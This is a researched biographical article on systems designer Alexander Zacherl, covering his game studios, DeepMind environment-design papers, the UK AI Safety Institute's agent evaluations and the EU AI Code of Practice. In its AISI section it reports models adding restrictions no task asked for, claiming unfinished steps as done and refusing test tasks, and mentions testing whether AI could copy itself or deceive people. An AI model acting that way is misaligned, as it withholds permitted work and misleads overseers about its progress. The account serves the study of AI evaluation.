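# Alexander Zacherl: systems designer at DeepMind, the UK AI Safety Institute and the EU Code of Practice

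## Who he is: the official biography, his own account and his career in games

Alexander Zacherl is a German systems designer, someone who designs the rules of a game or simulation and the behaviour that results. He began in video games, co-founding two small studios, and later joined the AI company DeepMind to design simulated worlds for research. He then helped set up the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and served as a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

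### The official biography and his own account

The European Commission described Zacherl as an independent systems designer in a note of 30 September 2024 introducing the people who would lead the drafting of the Code (reprinted in IEU Monitoring, 2024). The Commission says he helped build two teams when the UK institute was starting, one for technical research and one for autonomous systems evaluations. It says he had earlier worked at DeepMind on simulations and on environments for human interaction, as part of research into multi-agent reinforcement learning.

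In the DeepMind job description, reinforcement learning means training an AI agent by rewarding what it does, so that it learns by trial and error. The environment is the simulated world, with its rules and rewards, in which researchers train or test the agent. Work is multi-agent when several agents, or agents and people, act in the same environment. This work is close to game development, and researchers often use the same tools. DeepMind (2020) described general-purpose game engines, the software on which studios build games, as increasingly the most scalable way to make a wide range of interactive environments. Someone still has to decide what an agent can do in the environment and what earns it a reward.

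An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. An autonomous systems evaluation tests how well a model carries out long tasks by itself using tools.

The remaining terms come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform a wide range of tasks. Systemic risk is the possible large-scale harm from the most capable of these models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), published with the final text on 10 July 2025. Zacherl helped lead Working Group 2, the drafting group on risk identification and assessment, including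 evaluations.

Zacherl's biography is the only one of the thirteen in the Commission's note that lists no current university, company or other organisation, and it does not mention games. He writes far more about games in his own account. He says he is interested in playful experiences that help people interact, and in emergent social dynamics in systems that mix cooperation with competition. ("Emergent" means that the behaviour arises from the rules although nobody wrote it into them.) He gives his job title at DeepMind as "Environment Designer". The posts and research papers he lists match the official record.

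### Two studios

Zacherl played multiplayer games before he designed them. In Ultima Online, an early online fantasy game, he cut wood, made arrows and sold them outside a bank, and hunted ogres with his guild. In Braving Britannia's *Alex “Dbltnk” Zacherl*, a page for a book of players' memories, he recalled that until then he had played only with friends and family. Talking to strangers and forming guilds with them was new to him, and he liked the feeling of living in another world.

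He finished university in 2009 and went to that year's Game Developers Conference Europe looking for someone "mad enough to go indie with me", as he told Rejected Gamer (2011). There he met Alex Widl and a fellow student of Widl's, who were showing a prototype from their game design course. The three formed Bit Barons, went full-time in May 2010 and released Astroslugs, a puzzle game for PC and Mac, in January 2011. The game is weak evidence of Zacherl's own design work, because he was managing director, credited the idea to Widl and described his days as spreadsheets, contracts and testing. He said he had always wanted to be a programmer but had never got beyond half-finished prototypes.

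The second studio, Fairytale Distillery in Munich, was built around his own idea for a game. Ek's *Das Tal* (2015), a repost of a press release from the studio, traces the idea to 2004, when Zacherl stopped playing Shadowbane, an online game about warring player cities. He met his co-founder, Sebastian Dorda, at a conference in 2010, and they began work in the spring of 2013. They called the game Das Tal ("The Valley") and later renamed it The Exiled. Zacherl directed its design and managed the company. They spent the first year on interviews, prototypes, project plans and comparisons of technology, he said in Mein-MMO's *My MMO Interview* in 2014. By then the state of Bavaria had put in more than 80,000 euros. Zacherl thought the game's themes of cooperation, conflict and scarce resources had helped it meet the state's cultural and educational criteria. He had spoken about public funding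 for independent games at a Cologne conference in 2011.

### Credits, teaching and consulting

MobyGames, a database of game credits, links Alexander Zacherl to twelve games, but only two of the credits are for design. They are "Game Design" on San Juan, a 2012 iPad game, and "Additional Game Design" on the strategy game SpellForce III (2017). He is credited as a tester on five other games, thanked in four and listed as a backer of the open alpha in one. The entry omits The Exiled, his largest design job, so the evidence for that work comes from interviews and the studio's own announcements.

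He also taught full courses on innovative game concepts, prototyping and game engines at the Mediadesign Hochschule, a private college, in 2011 and 2013, and an introduction to game design at the SAE Institute in 2013. He organised GameCamp Munich and Global Game Jam events. His clients as an independent consultant have included the publishers Kalypso and Travian Games, Ravensburger's digital arm, the city of Munich, and Grimlore Games, the studio that made SpellForce III. He still takes on a limited amount of consulting work.

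In 2013, Zacherl gave a talk at the Game Design Dojo in Munich on the "mechanics, dynamics, aesthetics" model. Robin Hunicke, Marc LeBlanc and Robert Zubek set out the model in 2004, and it is still one of the standard ways of teaching game design. Mechanics are the rules and components of a game, dynamics are what happens when people play by those rules, and aesthetics are the feelings that playing produces. In poker, hidden cards and betting rounds are mechanics. Bluffing is a dynamic, since no rule requires it, and the tension of being bluffed is part of the aesthetics. A designer can write only the mechanics and has to shape the dynamics and aesthetics through them. Players feel the tension first and may never think about the rule behind it. In 2014, Zacherl gave another talk in Munich, called "Mechanics are the Message".

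### The Exiled as an example of systems design

The Exiled was a massively multiplayer online game (MMO), in which many people share one world, and it focused on combat between players. Players could attack anyone, anywhere, but risked losing good equipment they carried into combat. The studio's festival entry, IGF's *Das Tal*, describes how players would weigh risk against reward before picking a fight.

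Games like this are lively in the early weeks, while land is still free and alliances are loose. Then a few groups win and settle in, and newcomers have little chance against people with months of accumulated levels and equipment. Zacherl told Mein-MMO that stagnation is the end of every MMO. He wanted the whole game to consist of that early period, so his main rule was that every world would close after a set time, before the social order became fixed. Players would then start again in a new world, with equal chances for each person and clan.

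The time limit also allowed him to change other rules. An ordinary MMO makes players repeat dull tasks for hours ("grind") partly because the developer cannot let them reach the end too soon. An early finish does no harm in a world that lasts two weeks, which was the length in use when Zacherl spoke to Brilovely in July 2016 (*Fixed Duration Worlds, Clans, & Friendly Fire*). The plan in 2014 was to cap the experience points a character could earn in a day. Without a cap, he expected people to play for twelve hours a day to stay competitive, or to use macros and bots. By 2016 he was also describing a rule that gave new characters in an older world large boosts until they had nearly caught up. He had a personal reason for wanting this. After leaving school he could no longer play for eight hours a day, and he disliked losing to less skilful opponents who had spent the working day collecting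 better equipment.

His rule on friendly fire, under which attacks also hurt allies, was meant to discourage a common tactic. He complained to Brilovely that in most MMOs players cluster together and fire off attacks that cover a wide area, so the bigger group wins. With friendly fire, those attacks hurt the group's own members too. A swordsman who charges ahead can also block his own archers, and a careless healing spell may heal the enemy. Zacherl found that experienced players had more trouble with this than beginners because they had to unlearn old instincts.

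He used the map to sort players by group size. A fallen meteor might attract a single rival, whereas an attack on a wood camp would bring full groups from several clans, so people playing alone could find fights on their own scale. The planned ending would instead encourage cooperation, because all the players would face a common enemy from outside. Zacherl admitted to Mein-MMO that this partly reflected his own conviction that people have to work together on really big problems, such as economic crisis and climate change. In 2015, his colleague David Wells gave more detail in PC Gamer's *Das Tal is a sandbox PVP MMO in which the world will*. A computer-controlled army would appear and players who died would stay dead, though Wells stressed that all of this was still being planned.

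In an open letter from January 2015, which appears in Engadget's *Das Tal devs* (2015), Zacherl wrote that the game's view from above, its small worlds and its focus on players fighting each other instead of computer-controlled monsters all grew out of a tiny budget. He saw an advantage in the small worlds. A studio with one huge world needs one set of rules that suits everybody, but a studio with many small worlds can vary the rules or let players choose them. It could even try permanent death in one world without spoiling the game for the 99% who would hate it. Later that year he gave a talk in Berlin on much the same theme, called "Making an MMO on a dime".

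The game went on sale in early access, still unfinished, on 23 February 2017. It had been nominated for best independent game at the Gamescom trade fair the year before, as TechRaptor (2016) reported. Players could try it free for seven days and then pay once. In Mein-MMO's *The Exiled*, Zacherl defended this model as the fair one for a competitive game because nobody could buy an advantage.

During the alpha tests, the reviewer in Cubed3's *Das Tal (Hands-On) (PC) Preview* found a couple of clans that seemed bent on keeping everyone else from playing, partly by waiting at the bodies of people they had killed. MMO Fallout's *Early Access Ketchup* (2020) describes similar behaviour after launch, with high-level characters camping in the starting areas to kill newcomers. It is a hostile opinion piece, and its writer had quarrelled with the game's fans before, but it agrees on this point with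 the Cubed3 preview, which was otherwise fairly friendly. The game's rules also help explain the behaviour. Closing a world wiped out levels and land but left a clan's membership and habits intact, and those were enough to dominate the next world from its first day. The rule allowing attacks anywhere also did nothing to discourage strong players from picking on weak ones.

The studio's attempted fix failed in a similar way. In August 2017, with few players left, it limited the servers to three hours each evening so that people would be online together. According to MMO Fallout, newcomers downloaded the game, found it offline and never came back. In October the studio dropped the restriction and published its last patch notes. The blog's author also thought the promise of little grind had failed, because players still had to gather levels, materials and ability scrolls, and lost them at each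 reset. In late 2014, Engadget had reported that Zacherl expected the game to run until the late 2020s.

### Statements on AI

Zacherl has said much less on record about AI than about games. There is no known transcript of the video interview he gave Francesco Salerno for Ad Abstra in 2025, and no known statement on AI risk signed by him alone. His signed introduction to an unofficial website with the full text of the Code (Zacherl, 2025, in *Code of Practice*) is practical. He says he wants to make the document more accessible, asks readers to report mistakes, and refers anyone who needs the authoritative version to the official files.

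A joint statement from July 2025 by the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Code's safety and security chapter goes further. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it without individual names, but Zacherl is one of the nine people on the chapter's title page in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The statement is therefore good evidence of a position he endorsed in his official role, though it gives little indication of which parts he wrote or cared about most.

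The nine call their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but most of their statement covers what the Commission still has to do. Their main worry is the chapter's scope, because they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations, a measure of computation, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed that threshold within a few years. They ask the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than computation, or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. They also want regular reviews of the chapter, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, and a protected channel for whistleblowers.

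The nine also want the AI safety unit in the Commission's AI Office to grow to 100 staff, and a separate team to follow developments at the frontier of AI, which they say is currently nobody's job. They cite the institute that Zacherl had helped build as a model for recruitment. It attracted experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching candidates directly, paying well above normal government rates and hiring quickly.

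## Research at DeepMind: two papers and his part in them

Zacherl co-wrote two research papers at DeepMind that list who did what, so his work there is easier to establish than most of his career. The 2022 paper is about an agent that learns by watching another player. The 2023 paper is about an agent that works out the rules of an unfamiliar world by experiment. Both were published under the name DeepMind, before the company merged with Google Brain in April 2023 to become Google DeepMind. Neither gives dates for his employment.

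*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) lists eighteen contributors and credits Zacherl with "Environment design, environment development, agent analysis". Richard Everett is the only other person with a design credit, listed as "additional environment design" among his many other duties. Adrian Collister and Yanko Gitahy Oliveira shared the development work with Zacherl. Zacherl therefore probably did more than anyone else to design the world in the paper, though its central idea came from GoalCycle, an earlier and simpler grid game by Kamal Ndousse and colleagues.

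### The rules of GoalCycle3D

Cultural transmission is the passing of knowledge from one individual to another. To study it, the team needed a world in which an agent would gain a lot by watching someone who already knew what to do.

GoalCycle3D, which runs on the Unity game engine, is a square arena between 16 and 37 metres wide. It has bumpy ground and obstacles that a player must walk around, jump over or crouch under. Players score by visiting several coloured spheres in a repeating order that they aren't told. The software randomises the terrain, the spheres' positions and the order, so memorising one route doesn't help in the next game.

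The first sphere a player enters always earns 1 point. After that, each correct sphere earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. After a mistake, the player has to continue as if the wrong sphere were the first. Going back into the sphere just left earns nothing. The reverse order is also correct, so if A-B-C-D earns points, D-C-B-A does too.

There are (n−1)! possible circular orders of n spheres, because it makes no difference where the circle starts. Two of them are correct, one for each direction, so the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(n−1)!. That is 1/3 for four spheres, 1/12 for five and 1/60 for six.

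An agent that watches an expert complete one lap learns the whole order without risking a point. A lap of six spheres is only two visits longer than a lap of four, but guessing gets worse much faster as spheres are added. In a game with five spheres, a blind guess at the second one breaks even on average. If that guess succeeds, a blind guess at the third has a one-in-three chance of being right and loses a third of a point on average.

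A patient player with a good memory could still find the order alone, since each penalty rules out some possible orders. But a reinforcement learning agent first has to discover that strategy by chance, and most of its early attempts lose points. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) reported in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the later journal version of the study, that an agent trained without an expert ended up avoiding the spheres altogether.

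The rules left one possible loophole. A player might circle through only some of the spheres, accept a penalty on each lap and still gain points overall. The team tested this with a scripted player in a typical game with five spheres. Looping through four spheres was a poor strategy, averaging 12.6 points against 23.5 for the full circle.

### How the agent learned to imitate

During training, the expert was a scripted bot that knew the correct order. The agent received only its own score and a scan of its surroundings, which showed what kind of object lay in each direction and how far away it was. It had to translate the movements it saw the expert make into movements of its own.

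To ordinary reinforcement learning the team added five ingredients:

- **Memory:** a network that carries information from one moment to the next.
- **An expert:** the bot, moving through the same world as the agent.
- **Expert dropout:** the bot vanishes and reappears at random during a game. While it is gone, the agent can score well only by remembering what it saw.
- **Attention loss:** an extra training target, in which the agent has to predict where the other player is. This encourages it to notice that player at all.
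- **Automatic domain randomisation:** the software widens the range of difficulty, for example with larger worlds or more obstacles, when the agent is learning well from the expert, and narrows it when the agent falls behind.

The team also needed a measure of how much the agent had learned from the expert. Let E be the expert's score, and let A_full, A_half and A_solo be the agent's scores when the expert stays for the whole game, leaves halfway through or never appears. The measure is

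CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

If an agent ignores the expert, it scores about the same in all three cases, so its CT is near 0. A pure follower matches the expert's score while the expert is present and scores nothing alone, so its CT is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½, or 0.75. An agent that follows the expert and then remembers gets close to 1.

In a small, flat world with four spheres, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, and then towards 1 as it learned to remember what the expert had done. CT then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to test possible orders for itself and no longer needed the expert. The team saw this skill only in agents that had first learned to imitate. Losing the need for an expert was unwelcome in an agent meant to learn from people, and the widening range of difficulty prevented it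 by keeping the expert useful.

### Results and limits

The best agent reached a CT of 0.85 in open worlds with four spheres, on test games it had not trained on and with a human demonstrating. It did less well with five spheres. When the team removed the memory, the expert or the attention loss, the agent could not even partly solve a five-sphere game. Without expert dropout, it followed the expert well but could not continue alone. The full version kept scoring for several rounds after the expert left, although its training games lasted only two rounds.

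The most convincing test used the rule that the order works in both directions. An agent might do better alongside an expert without learning anything specific from it, but it would then have no reason to prefer the expert's direction. Over 1,000 trials, the agent went the same way round as the expert on every lap it completed. The team borrowed this test from animal research, where a 1965 experiment on budgerigars had used it. A rule of the game let the team distinguish copying from other explanations, which is a good example of what environment design can contribute to research.

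The agent also copied mistakes. If the bot demonstrated a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept repeating it after the bot had left. The agent still remembered the route when up to 30% of the expert's movement was random, but it could not guard against an expert that misled it. The team calls this objective misgeneralisation, which means that an agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, so copying them had amounted to the same thing as scoring points. The team proposed training with a mixture of good and bad experts, so that the agent would learn which ones to follow.

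The evidence about learning from humans is thin. One member of the study team, who already knew the correct order, played every test game. The researchers recorded the routes and replayed them beside the agent, so the player could not react to it. The team accepts that recordings of one person support no statistical claim about people in general. The team also could not tell whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or just a path across the ground. Moving the spheres as the expert left would have settled that.

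The journal version appeared in *Nature Communications* on 28 November 2023, with the same eighteen authors and the new company name. In it, Bhoopchand and colleagues are more cautious about how widely the method applies. They give a qualified "no" to the question of whether the same ingredients would be enough outside GoalCycle3D. The method needs an expert that the agent can see and the researchers can remove, along with a large supply of random worlds. It also assumes that the first reward is easy to find, that the correct order never changes during a game and that no mistake is permanent.

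### XLand 2.0 and its production rules

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) to solve unfamiliar problems by trial and error within minutes, in a world where permanent mistakes are common. The paper lists Zacherl as one of thirteen core contributors and credits him with "design leadership, agent analysis, task authoring, visualisation, human experiments".

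He is the only person credited with "design leadership", which the paper does not define. He shared his other duties, as one of six people who wrote tasks and one of seven who worked on the human experiments. The simulated world, XLand 2.0, extended an environment that another DeepMind team had published in 2021. The contribution list credits Adrian Collister and Maria Loks-Thompson, not him, with "XLand development", and the acknowledgements thank Wojciech Czarnecki for an early version of its main new feature, the production rules.

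A production rule works like a crafting recipe in a game. It consists of a condition, such as a yellow sphere being within a metre of a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition is met, the objects named in it vanish and the new ones appear. The objects one rule produces can trigger another, so rules can form chains. The designer can show the rules to the player or hide some or all of them. Four shapes, three colours and a few relations such as "touching" and "holding" combine into more than 10^40 possible tasks.

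In the task Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One of two hidden rules creates the cube from the right combination of objects, and the other destroys objects the player needs. Poor visibility and drops that the player cannot climb back up make the task harder. A wrong combination can ruin the attempt, but the player also learns from it what to avoid next time.

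The players, human or AI, get several attempts, called trials. In XLand 2.0, each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the player keeps its memory. With one or two trials at Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried combinations and reached either the solution or a dead end. With more trials, it collected the right objects more directly. Given eight trials, it did almost as well in the last one as a version of AdA with extra training on the test tasks. Its network did not change during the trials, so all the improvement came from what it held in memory.

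AdA had trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks, with software selecting those at the limit of AdA's ability. On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, extra trials improved its performance on more than 80% of them.

The environment seems to have mattered as much as the size of the network. In one experiment the team kept the goals, objects and rules but replaced the varied landscapes with a single empty room. Larger networks then did worse beyond a certain size, whereas in the varied landscapes they kept improving up to the largest size tested. However, the two groups of agents also had different "teachers", the already trained networks that each agent began by imitating. The team acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of the teachers from that of the landscapes, so the experiment is weaker evidence for careful environment design than it would otherwise be.

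The researchers also wrote 28 tasks for two players with a shared goal. In Lemon Eater, only one player can "eat" the yellow spheres, so the other has to help bring them over. In Pass Over the Wall, a barrier separates the players, and each has objects that the other needs. Several more imitate Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together. A version of AdA that had trained partly on two-player tasks learned to divide the work with a copy of itself. The researchers did not test how well it cooperated with people. The two-player tasks are close to Zacherl's stated interest in cooperation, but the paper does not record who wrote each one.

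### The comparison with human players

People played the 30 single-player tasks that the team had written, which were meant to be intuitive to humans and to call for very different kinds of behaviour. In Don't Peek, the player scores from the start but destroys any object it looks at, so the best strategy is to stare at the sky. In Push, Don't Lift, objects vanish when the player picks them up, so the player has to discover that it can push them with its body.

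The team recruited 100 players and gave each of them 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the basic rules. Each player then attempted all 30 test tasks in their own order. Because people can't forget a task they have already tried, each player got each task only once, with a fixed allowance of one, two, three, five or eight trials. Technical problems such as lost internet connections spoiled 3.4% of the 3,000 sessions, which left about 19 players for each combination of task and allowance.

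The team compared the median score in the last trial. Both AdA and the humans did better when they had more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the humans. But there were large differences on some tasks. People could solve Spacer Tool, where the player must use one object to push two others together, and AdA could not. Tasks of that kind were extremely rare in its training. The human players could not solve one version of Small Workstation, probably because it requires very precise handling of objects on top of a plateau, but AdA could.

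The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a trained AdA needs about as many attempts as a person to get better at short tasks like these. It is weaker evidence on who played better. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, and the team measured everyone against a version of AdA with extra training on the same tasks. The team's second graph scales humans and AdA each to their own best result, which makes their rates of improvement easier to compare but removes the difference in how well they played.

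A further problem, disclosed in an appendix, is that the researchers used scores on the hand-written tasks to choose the training settings for their best agent, though AdA never trained on the tasks themselves. This gave AdA an advantage over the human players, and the paper includes no estimate of its size.

The result also does not mean that AdA learns as efficiently as a person overall. AdA had practised on an enormous number of XLand tasks, while the players had done 23. But the players had a lifetime of experience handling real objects, so there is no obvious way to compare AdA's preparation with theirs.

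Bauer and colleagues published the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. Some of this research has since moved from worlds that people build out of explicit rules to worlds that a neural network generates. Jack Parker-Holder, another core contributor to AdA, now works on such "world models" as a source of unlimited training environments, according to TWIML's *Jack Parker-Holder*. In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turns a text prompt into a world that the user can explore in real time. By 2026 the agents in wide use were large language models using software tools, the kind that Zacherl's next team set out to test.

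## Helping to build the UK AI Safety Institute

The European Commission says Zacherl helped build the technical research and autonomous systems evaluations teams at the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), but neither the Commission nor Zacherl gives his job title or dates there. The progress reports from October 2023, February 2024 and May 2024 introduce the institute's senior recruits but not him, and no known AISI publication names him.

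The technology investor Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, recalled in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that he began hiring researchers in July 2023. By 30 September 2024 the Commission was describing Zacherl as independent, so he probably worked at the institute at some point in those fifteen months, most likely early on. According to a progress report quoted by Computer Weekly, the team already included people with experience at DeepMind in September 2023, but the quoted passage doesn't include their names.

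### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. ("Frontier" AI means the most advanced models of the day.) When Hogarth arrived that June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Rajkumar also became a vice-chair of the EU Code's group on technical risk mitigation, according to the Commission's note in IEU Monitoring.

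The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for advanced AI, because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Its hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to work for the government. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) admitted that it could not compete with industry on pay and was relying on the appeal of the mission. It measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 3 in June to 50 after eleven weeks and 150 by the end of October.

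The government turned the Taskforce into a permanent institute in November 2023, when the UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute's staff. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and help governments, companies and researchers share information. DSIT started the Taskforce with £100 million and promised to maintain the institute's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute still needed it.

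DSIT hoped that the institute's tests would give early warning of the most serious risks and help governments and companies make better decisions. It also argued that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. The institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and had no responsibility for release decisions.

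At the summit, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing, with 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had more than 30 by May. *Our First Year*, a review by Ilott and Leung, counted 16 models tested and thousands of hours spent building the tests. AISI now reports more than 100 technical staff.

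In February 2024, Hogarth listed four areas of testing: autonomous systems, misuse, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. The autonomous systems team was to study AI that acts partly by itself in the real world, including whether it could copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful AI. The OECD introduced Alan Cooney as the team's head at a 2024 event. No known source shows who led the team before him, or whether Zacherl ever led it.

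### How an autonomous systems evaluation works

Testers can assess a chatbot's knowledge by asking it questions, but to find out what a model can do by itself, they have to give it a task and the means to carry it out. One example AISI has published is fixing a problem on a computer that runs Linux.

The testers first need a faulty machine and an instruction to repair it. AISI used several versions of some tasks, such as different faults of similar difficulty, so that the result would not depend on one lucky or unlucky choice.

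A language model only produces text, so the testers also need a "scaffold", software that turns the text into actions. AISI's scaffold let the model run Python programs, type commands into the computer and edit files. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. The attempt ends when the model completes the task or reaches a limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

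A poor scaffold can greatly lower a capable model's score, so AISI tested its own on GAIA, a public set of tasks for AI assistants. The scaffold scored 25%, against 24% and 32% for two leading rivals, which suggested that it was close to the best available.

Scoring is easiest when software can check the outcome. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a common method called "capture the flag", borrowed from computer security training. The designer hides a piece of text, the flag, where the model can reach it only by completing the necessary steps. A program then compares the model's answer with the flag, so nobody has to judge how well the model worked.

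The last step is to set a human baseline, which makes the score easier to interpret. For its agent tasks, AISI estimated how long an expert software engineer would need, which is a weaker baseline than watching people do the work. An estimated time shows roughly how big a job the model can handle, but not whether the model does it better than a person. In AISI's biology and chemistry tests from the same period, specialists answered the questions themselves, with web search and up to an hour for each one. Human trials also require choices that affect the result, such as how skilled the participants should be and whether to reward them for doing well.

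### The agent results of May 2024

AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, from tests it had run in April on five models already in public use. It referred to the models by colours instead of their names. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (AISI, 2024) gave agent results for only three of the five.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated time for a human expert | Under 1 hour | Over 4 hours, up to 20 |
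| Examples | Fixing a Linux machine, making a web server | Building a web app, improving an agent's scaffold |
| Token limit | 300,000 | 10 million |
| Attempts at each version | 10 | 5 |
| Purple and Blue models | Completed 20–40% | Completed none |
| Green model | Completed under 10% | Unclear whether tested |

AISI first lists the Green model among those tested on both sets of tasks, but then says it did not attempt the long ones.

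On short tasks, the models often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks, they began with good plans but did not test their work enough or failed to correct early mistakes. They sometimes added restrictions that were not in the task, or proceeded as if they had finished a step when they had not. Some reached the first milestones of a long task.

The percentages are averages over repeated attempts, so they measure reliability as well as ability. AISI counted a cybersecurity challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts, which makes those scores look better by comparison. A model with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt would average 33% by the first method but score about 70% by the second, because it would fail all three attempts only about 30% of the time. The models still showed a similar weakness in cybersecurity.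 The best of them solved more than half of the 83 challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with the 12 meant for university students.

Another limitation of the agent results is that most of the tasks came from GAIA and from a public collection by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do by themselves. Models may have seen public tasks in their training data, which would raise their scores. AISI checked for this in the cybersecurity tests by writing ten private challenges, and the models did about as well on those. It wrote only two of the agent tasks itself, one short and one long, which is too few for a similar check. It also used GAIA both to check its scaffold and as a source of short tasks. If the team adjusted the scaffold to do well on GAIA, that could have raised the scores a little.

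These problems would all make the models look better than they were, and the models still completed no long task, so the problems don't weaken the main finding. A better scaffold might have changed the result, though. AISI said its work gave no assurance that any model was safe or unsafe, and that people might use the models in ways its tests had not anticipated. It planned to add tests that followed specific dangers from start to finish, tests of small parts of those tasks, and scaffolds in which several agents interact.

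That last plan is close to Zacherl's earlier research, but there is no evidence that he was responsible for it. AISI credits the whole publication to "Technical Staff".

### What makes a sound task

*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, later set out what the team expected of a good evaluation and the rules for submitting a new one to the institute. Its seven listed authors include Cooney but not Zacherl.

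Several of the rules are meant to ensure that a failure is due to the model. Developers must show that a person or a leading model has completed at least one version of the task, since a score of zero might otherwise only mean that the task is broken. They must also run the task on a leading model and read the records for technical faults. In 2025 the institute examined 6,390 records of agent tests, and AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes problems such as models refusing to do a task and faults in their use of tools. A success rate alone would not distinguish a model that refused from one that tried and failed.

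Black and colleagues also recommend that each task measure one ability and avoid unrelated obstacles. For example, if a task requires a very strict answer format, a model may solve the problem and still fail. They advise designers to ask experts how they would do the job, because experts often have tools and methods that make it easier. Without those tools, a model may do badly at a task that is much easier than it looks.

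Scoring must be automatic, preferably with a clear pass or fail and measures of partial progress. The standard discourages asking another AI model to rate the work, because these ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias, but a model may compare an answer with the correct one. For long tasks, the team recommends testing the main steps separately as well as the whole task. Separate tests would have made the 2024 results more informative, because a zero on a twenty-hour task gives little idea of how close the model came.

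Each submission must include a unique string of characters, which lets the institute detect whether the task has ended up in a model's training data. Designers should replace live websites with fixed copies where they can, so that changes to the sites don't affect the score. The task should be hard enough to remain useful for the next 12 to 24 months. Designers must not encourage the agent to do anything unsafe or illegal in the real world, and should use a simulation or test a harmless part of the task instead.

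These rules suggest why an evaluation team might want someone who had designed environments for reinforcement learning. This is an inference, as neither Zacherl nor the institute has explained how he used that experience. In both jobs, a designer decides what an agent can do and what counts as success, then looks for ways the score could mislead. But a reward in training changes how the agent behaves, whereas an evaluation is supposed only to measure it. Random variation was also useful in Zacherl's DeepMind worlds, while an evaluation should give the same model much the same score each time.

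The 2024 results are now well out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave models a success rate of over 40% on hour-long software tasks in 2025, up from under 5% in late 2023. In 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, when Zacherl was already working on the EU Code.

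## Vice-chair for the EU Code of Practice

On 30 September 2024, the European Commission named Zacherl as one of two vice-chairs of Working Group 2. The other was Marta Ziosi, an Oxford researcher who works on standards for frontier AI. The chair was Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, who studies the use of AI in science and medicine. The selection criteria were expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance, according to the announcement in IEU Monitoring. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) later explained that independence included having no financial interests. The work was unpaid.

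Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, which concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The other three groups dealt only with models that pose systemic risk. Working Group 2 wrote the rules on finding and measuring those risks, Working Group 3 covered technical safeguards, and Working Group 4 covered how companies manage risk internally.

### What a vice-chair did

The European Commission's call for participants (2024) made chairs and vice-chairs responsible for synthesising submissions from a public consultation and from participants in the drafting. The consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

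The drafters then worked in rounds. On 23 October 2024 they met the companies that provide general-purpose models. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024) explains that chairs and vice-chairs would lead the discussion with questions based on the companies' submissions. Participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

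The first draft came out on 14 November. The working groups met the following week, when participants commented, questioned the chairs and answered polls. The drafters also received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They presented their work to the member states' representatives and the European Parliament, and published the second draft on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline for written comments. In it they acknowledged that they had had little time, and warned that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not yet reached it.

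Working Group 2 discussed the second draft on 15 January 2025. The third draft was due in mid-February and appeared on 11 March. The AI Act required a finished Code by 2 May, but the final version came out on 10 July.

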